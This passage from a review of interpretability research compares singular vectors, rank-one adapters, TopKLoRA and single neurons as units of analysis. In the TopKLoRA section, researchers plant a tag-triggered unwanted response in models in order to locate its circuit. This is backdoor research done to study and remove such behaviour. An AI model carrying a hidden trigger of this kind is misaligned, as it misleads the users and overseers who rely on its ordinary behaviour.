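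Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) labelled singular vectors on a much larger scale in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. They took the top three pieces of both products in all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B, a language model from Meta. Each piece has two vectors, and they counted both signs of each vector, which gave 12,288 directions. A language model wrote a label for each direction based on the 16 excerpts that activated that direction most. The researchers then tested whether the label could be used to pick out eight activating excerpts from a set of 28. They scored this with F1, which is 1 if all eight and no others are picked. Random guessing would score 0.143.

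One head has two quite different query–key pieces:

| Piece | Label for current token | F1 | Label for earlier token | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "from" followed by a place | 0.85 | "Inc", file extensions and abbreviations of places | 0.67 |
| Second | Christmas and other festivals | 0.96 | Months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |

The second piece makes the word "pumpkin" attend to an earlier "Halloween". When Cho and colleagues set that piece's singular value to zero, this attention weakened, as expected from the labels. This tested one piece directly, but on a chosen example, and it measured attention rather than the model's final predictions.

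The label scores are weaker evidence. Many directions scored zero, and Cho and colleagues warn that automatic labelling produces plausible labels even for random directions. They also accept that a singular vector may mix several features, and that one feature may need several vectors. Their choice of the top three pieces is another limitation, because the pieces that mattered in other models often had small singular values.

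Llama models also use rotary position embedding, so the query–key product changes with the distance between tokens. Cho and colleagues decomposed the product without this rotation. Because of the rotation, Merullo and colleagues could not calculate their composition score for queries and keys in such models, although they did find a single dominant inhibition piece in one of them, Pythia-160M. In a toy network with rotation, Franco and colleagues found that the singular vectors of the unrotated product still matched the features, including a pair whose effect depended on distance. It is uncertain whether this holds for the heads of a large model.

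### Describing and editing the heads of an image model

CLIP is a model that places images and captions in a shared space, so a write direction in its image network can be compared directly with the vectors for words and phrases. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) described each value–output singular vector in the last four layers as a weighted sum of a few phrases. One vector combined "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Another combined "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so its theme seems to be pairs.

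The phrases most similar to a vector formed a coherent list but missed much of its content, while phrases chosen only to rebuild the vector as exactly as possible had less in common with each other. The researchers' method balances coherence and exactness, but even 50 phrases did not completely rebuild every vector. The missing part seems to matter little for classification, because classification accuracy barely fell when the researchers replaced the last layer's vectors with the rebuilt versions.

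They tested the descriptions on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which some birds appear against the wrong habitat. A language model picked out the vectors whose descriptions concerned backgrounds, and the researchers set those vectors' singular values to zero. The last column gives the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background.

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
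|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular vectors removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background vectors removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random baseline makes this one of the better tests of singular vectors, because it shows that the descriptions identified parts that matter for backgrounds. But the edit removed a set of vectors, so it doesn't show that any one of them has a separable function. Most of the improvement came from removing whole heads, and dividing the heads into singular vectors added only 0.9 points overall and 2.6 points for the worst group.

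Other edits had smaller effects. Rescaling vectors by their relevance to flowers raised accuracy on a flower dataset from 76.5% to 77.5%. When Gentile and colleagues suppressed vectors associated with nudity and violence, the model retrieved the safe caption for an unsafe image 40.4% of the time, up from 38.9%. A version of CLIP that other researchers trained for this purpose did so 62.3% of the time. Much of what the model uses to recognise unsafe images probably lies outside the vectors with unsafe descriptions.

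## Rank-one adapters and single neurons

An analyst using VPD or the SVD starts with a trained weight matrix and has to choose how to split it into pieces. There is no such choice with a rank-one adapter, which researchers add to a matrix as a single piece and then train, or with a neuron, which is part of the architecture and has its own input and output weights. Studying these units can therefore show whether pieces become interpretable when the split is fixed.

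### An update with one pair of directions

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which earlier served as a comparison for hand edits, keeps the original matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

The r rows of A are read directions, the r columns of B are the matching write directions, and the constant α scales the update. If r is 2 or more, an invertible matrix can mix the pieces without changing BA, as with any group of pieces in one matrix. If r is 1, that matrix is a single number, which can only rescale or reverse the two directions.

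The directions are therefore unique for a given update, but a second training run could produce a different rank-one adapter that improves the model just as much. An adapter also describes a change to the model, and that change may not match any mechanism the model had before.

### Reasoning through 448 adapters

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used rank-one adapters to study reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. They trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They put one rank-one adapter on each of the seven matrices in each of the 64 layers. Together, the 448 adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

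| Benchmark | Original model | With rank-one adapters | With all weights retrained | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so one more correct answer would have raised the recovered share by 9 points. But the adapters provide most of the gain on all three benchmarks.

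Each adapter produces one number per token. Ward and colleagues had GPT-5 mini look at the 64 passages where each adapter's number was strongest, write a description of them and judge how well it fitted. GPT-5 mini classified 22% of the adapters as "cleanly monosemantic", meaning that every passage fitted one specific description. The researchers highlight adapters for the word "Wait", for single-letter variables in mathematics and for the numbers that mark positions in a molecule.

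For comparison, Ward and colleagues ran the same procedure on the first 60 neurons of every MLP in the original model. The adapters were clean about as often as the neurons, though the adapters responded more to things like problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that steer an argument. Ward and colleagues consider the similar rate a good result because other researchers already use neurons for practical work.

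They then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 readings together. It found about 2,000 features, of which the judge rated 62% clean and another 22% broad but consistent. One feature responds to "is" when it means equality in a mathematical definition, and another to "closed" in topology.

A combination of adapters can be easier to interpret than any one of them alone. Suppose two adapters read 2 and 2 on equations, but 2 and −2 on expressions of hesitation. The first adapter's examples look mixed because it is active on both kinds of text, but the two readings together distinguish equations from hesitation. With 2,000 features in 448 readings, much of what the adapters respond to must be spread over several adapters in this way.

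The rise from 22% to 62% partly reflects how narrow the features are. An autoencoder that allows only 16 active features on average tends to find specific ones, such as a feature the researchers display that responds to the formula for the volume of a sphere. The autoencoder also shows which patterns are present in the readings, but it doesn't show that later layers use each pattern separately.

The evidence from changing individual components is weaker. When Ward and colleagues removed adapters one at a time, those on the MLP matrices affected the output more than those in attention. Their attempts to steer the model along an adapter's direction were inconclusive. They saw an effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, where the model tended to write "Wait" and reconsider.

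### Unique directions that are still hard to read

Masiak and colleagues conclude from this experiment that fixing a piece's directions is not enough to make it interpretable. They argue that a rank-one adapter's readings respond to many unrelated things "by construction", because a single direction has to carry everything the training adds. They also warn against reading too much into how the write direction moves during training. Later work found that this direction rotates suddenly even in models trained on harmless data, although earlier researchers had linked the same rotation to the moment when a model learned to misbehave.

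"By construction" is too strong, since an adapter that has only one simple thing to learn could have a single clear meaning. But reasoning is a varied skill, and each matrix in Ward and colleagues' model had only one piece with which to adapt to all of it. VPD can give a matrix thousands of pieces, and its penalties discourage a piece from serving several purposes, so the 22% is a poor guide to how many of VPD's subcomponents are readable.

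TopKLoRA, the method of Masiak and colleagues, gives each matrix many rank-one pieces but lets only a few act on any token:

ΔWx = (α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

TopK keeps only the k largest readings. In one 2-billion-parameter model, each adapted matrix had 64 pieces, with at most eight active at a time. The researchers trained models to follow instructions and to give a fixed, unwanted response whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. They then searched for a circuit, a set of pieces that passed two tests. Removing the circuit had to stop the unwanted response on every test prompt, and removing all other adapter pieces had to preserve the response.

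The table gives the median size of the circuit as a share of all the adapter's pieces, over five training runs:

| Model | Layers adapted | Ordinary LoRA | TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | One | 89.3% | 22.3% |
| 2 billion parameters | Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| 2 billion parameters | All | 41.2% | 3.4% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | One | 96.9% | 68.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Nine | 90.7% | 22.7% |
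| 1.5 billion parameters | All | 58.3% | 9.7% |

In the nine-layer version of the larger model, removing the TopKLoRA circuit kept 98% of the adapter's improvement in instruction following, compared with 28% for ordinary LoRA. Removing the same number of random TopKLoRA pieces left the unwanted response in place, so the effect was specific to the circuit.

The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary LoRA, because the same adapter can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways, and a better split might confine the response to fewer pieces. The experiment still shows that training with sparsity yields pieces that researchers can use as they are.

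Those pieces still work in large groups. A circuit containing 7.4% of the pieces in the nine-layer version has about 300 of them. Masiak and colleagues did not try to interpret the pieces individually, so their results show how well a set can be separated from the rest, but not whether each piece is interpretable.

The set of pieces that makes up the circuit isn't unique either. In another experiment, the researchers trained only certain pieces on the examples of the unwanted response, so they knew the circuit had to be in those pieces. Removing all of them always stopped the response. But keeping only those pieces preserved it in just two of eleven models, because some of them suppressed the response when the rest of the adapter was missing. Smaller sets chosen from these pieces worked in all eleven. Masiak and colleagues infer that several equivalent circuits exist. Two analysts could therefore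 agree on every piece in an adapter but disagree about which ones make up the mechanism.

### How a neuron differs from a linear piece

In an MLP without a gate, and ignoring constant terms, the output is a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ dᵢ f(uᵢᵀx)

Here uᵢ is the row of the up matrix that feeds neuron i, dᵢ is the column of the down matrix that carries its output, and f is the nonlinear function. Like a rank-one piece, a neuron reads from one direction and writes to one direction, but it applies f to the value it reads before writing.

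Many newer models add a gate matrix, which gives each neuron a second read direction gᵢ. Neuron i then contributes

dᵢ × SiLU(gᵢᵀx) × (uᵢᵀx)

where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This function is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The gate reading therefore controls how much of the up reading gets through:

| Gate reading | Up reading | Neuron's activation |
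|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 |

A linear piece with a reading of 3 writes three times its write direction, whatever else the input contains. The neuron writes almost nothing unless its gate is open, so it can respond to a combination of two conditions. With a linear piece, later parts of the network have to combine the conditions.

The nonlinearity f also stops analysts from mixing neurons, because applying f to a mixture of readings is not the same as applying it to each reading and then mixing the results. The split into neurons is exact, needs no training and leaves no Δ. As with a linear piece, though, the sign of a gated neuron's activation is a convention, and the neuron can have different roles when its activation is positive and when it is negative.

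### The case for neurons as units

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, a project he started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

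Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to detect unrelated things came to do so during training by extending from one thing to a related one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only at the end of training might call what it detects an arbitrary mixture.

He also retrained InceptionV1, an image classifier that had provided some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99–100% of the neurons became easy to interpret. If the neurons had been polysemantic because the network had too few of them, improving the architecture alone should not have fixed the problem.

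The 90% figure depends on several choices, as Cammarata acknowledges. Counting weaker activations brings in more side topics, such as other voyages and steam engines for a Titanic neuron. Counting poles instead of neurons raises the figure, because a neuron that responds to two unrelated things, one on each side of zero, counts as two clean poles. A rank-one piece would also look cleaner if researchers labelled its positive and negative readings separately.

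Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They named three results that would have counted against neurons: single neurons rarely having an identifiable role, their strong activations coming from inputs that no short description covers, and descriptions failing to predict when a neuron is active.

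Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations.

To find a neuron's roles, they traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way, so some neurons that would count as polysemantic when judged by whether their activating texts look alike would have one main role by this measure.

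Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since a vague label such as "American politics" would often be enough to rule out random text. In a harder test, the judge predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was removed, substituting the predicted values repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. This is better evidence than a label alone, because the description has to predict the neuron's response to the text precisely enough to replace it.

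### What a neuron writes

The Goodfire tests mostly concern when a neuron is active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what neurons write. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about the writer of a Gospel. What the neuron writes has the same simple meaning in both cases, even though the inputs are unrelated and an automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

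Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not neurons, so a neuron could still add different concepts in different cases, for example by changing sign. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model.

To read the outputs, they used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a direction inside the model promotes. It averages the effects of small changes over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of these positions add enough noise to make the average unreliable, and propose a version that mostly discards those positions. A noisy lens could miss a neuron's second concept, which would make the neuron appear to represent only one.

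Facts were harder to isolate. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A neuron can therefore be interpretable even if removing it alone does not remove a fact.

Adding a concept is easier than removing one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap pushed models along the write directions of chosen neurons and changed their behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They chose these neurons because their descriptions or outputs suited the task, so the results do not show how well a typical neuron would do.

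### Objections to the neuron results

Several studies still treat neurons as poor units of analysis. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* assumes that a neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description of such a neuron is too vague, so it groups the neuron's activations by meaning before describing them. In practice, these groups resemble the modes of Tigges and colleagues, who disagree mainly about how often a neuron has more than one mode that matters.

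*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave more complete and easier to understand explanations of the image classifier AlexNet than neurons did. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet predates the architectural improvements that Cammarata credits with making neurons clean, so the two findings may be compatible.

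A more direct challenge came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which reports tests on 23 open models. For each model, the researchers measured how many neurons they had to keep on every token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%:

| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
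| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. A full explanation of one prediction would therefore have more parts in a larger model, even if every part were easy to read.

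The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also looks less sparse when all its experts are counted. Their 92.2% figure covers the experts that the router chooses but omits one expert that handles every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Tigges and colleagues' rule, or 12% if all the neurons were ranked together.

The router may also be part of why the neurons look interpretable. In two other mixture-of-experts models, each expert neuron activated most strongly on only a few different tokens. When the researchers grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent clarity therefore came from receiving only presorted text. The researchers did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

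These measurements weaken the claim that few neurons matter at a time. They provide less evidence about whether the neurons that do matter are interpretable, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate labelling study.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that descriptions are most useful on text unlike the data behind them. The post proposes testing the neuron descriptions on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on rare tokens that cause odd behaviour and on prompts designed to defeat safety training. The same tests would be worth running on subcomponents, whose labels also come from ordinary text.

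### Neurons and learned subcomponents

Each column of a down matrix is a rank-one piece that reads one neuron, so Shone and Dunlap's findings are direct evidence that some rank-one pieces write something interpretable. But the same matrix can be split in other ways. VPD's pieces can read combinations of neurons, and a neuron's clear meaning does not carry over to a combination.

The two splits differ even in a simple case. Suppose that two neurons always have the same activation a and write along d₁ and d₂. Splitting by neuron takes two pieces. VPD could instead use one subcomponent that reads the average of the two activations and writes d₁ + d₂, and another that reads half their difference and writes d₁ − d₂. These add up to the same matrix. The second subcomponent always reads zero, so the first alone produces the combined output of both neurons. VPD's importance penalty favours this split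 because the network never needs the second subcomponent.

Such sharing may explain why VPD finds fewer live subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons, which Linsefors (2026) uses as evidence in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. The four-layer model has 12,288 neurons but only 9,972 live subcomponents, even counting those in attention. Limited capacity in the decomposition is unlikely to be the cause, because the number of live subcomponents stayed nearly constant when Bushnaq and colleagues increased the capacity.

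Linsefors concludes that the residual stream probably holds more features than it has dimensions, but that the neuron layer doesn't need to hold more features than it has neurons. She also argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference. The count supports her view only if VPD finds all the mechanisms, and it could be too low if VPD merges several into one piece.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that although polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence of superposition, superposition among neurons always makes them polysemantic. So if most neurons have only one job, they are not in superposition, and a decomposition of the MLP would need few pieces beyond the neurons themselves. The residual stream could still be in superposition, and the directions that the neurons read and write would then overlap.

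Neurons are also a demanding baseline for learned subcomponents. Finding them takes no training and they are the same for every analyst, so subcomponents of the MLP have to be more readable, easier to edit or fewer in number to justify their training. In the four-layer model, there are at least fewer subcomponents than neurons. Attention has no such baseline, because its query, key, value and output matrices have no nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. An analyst who wants rank-one units there has to choose the directions.
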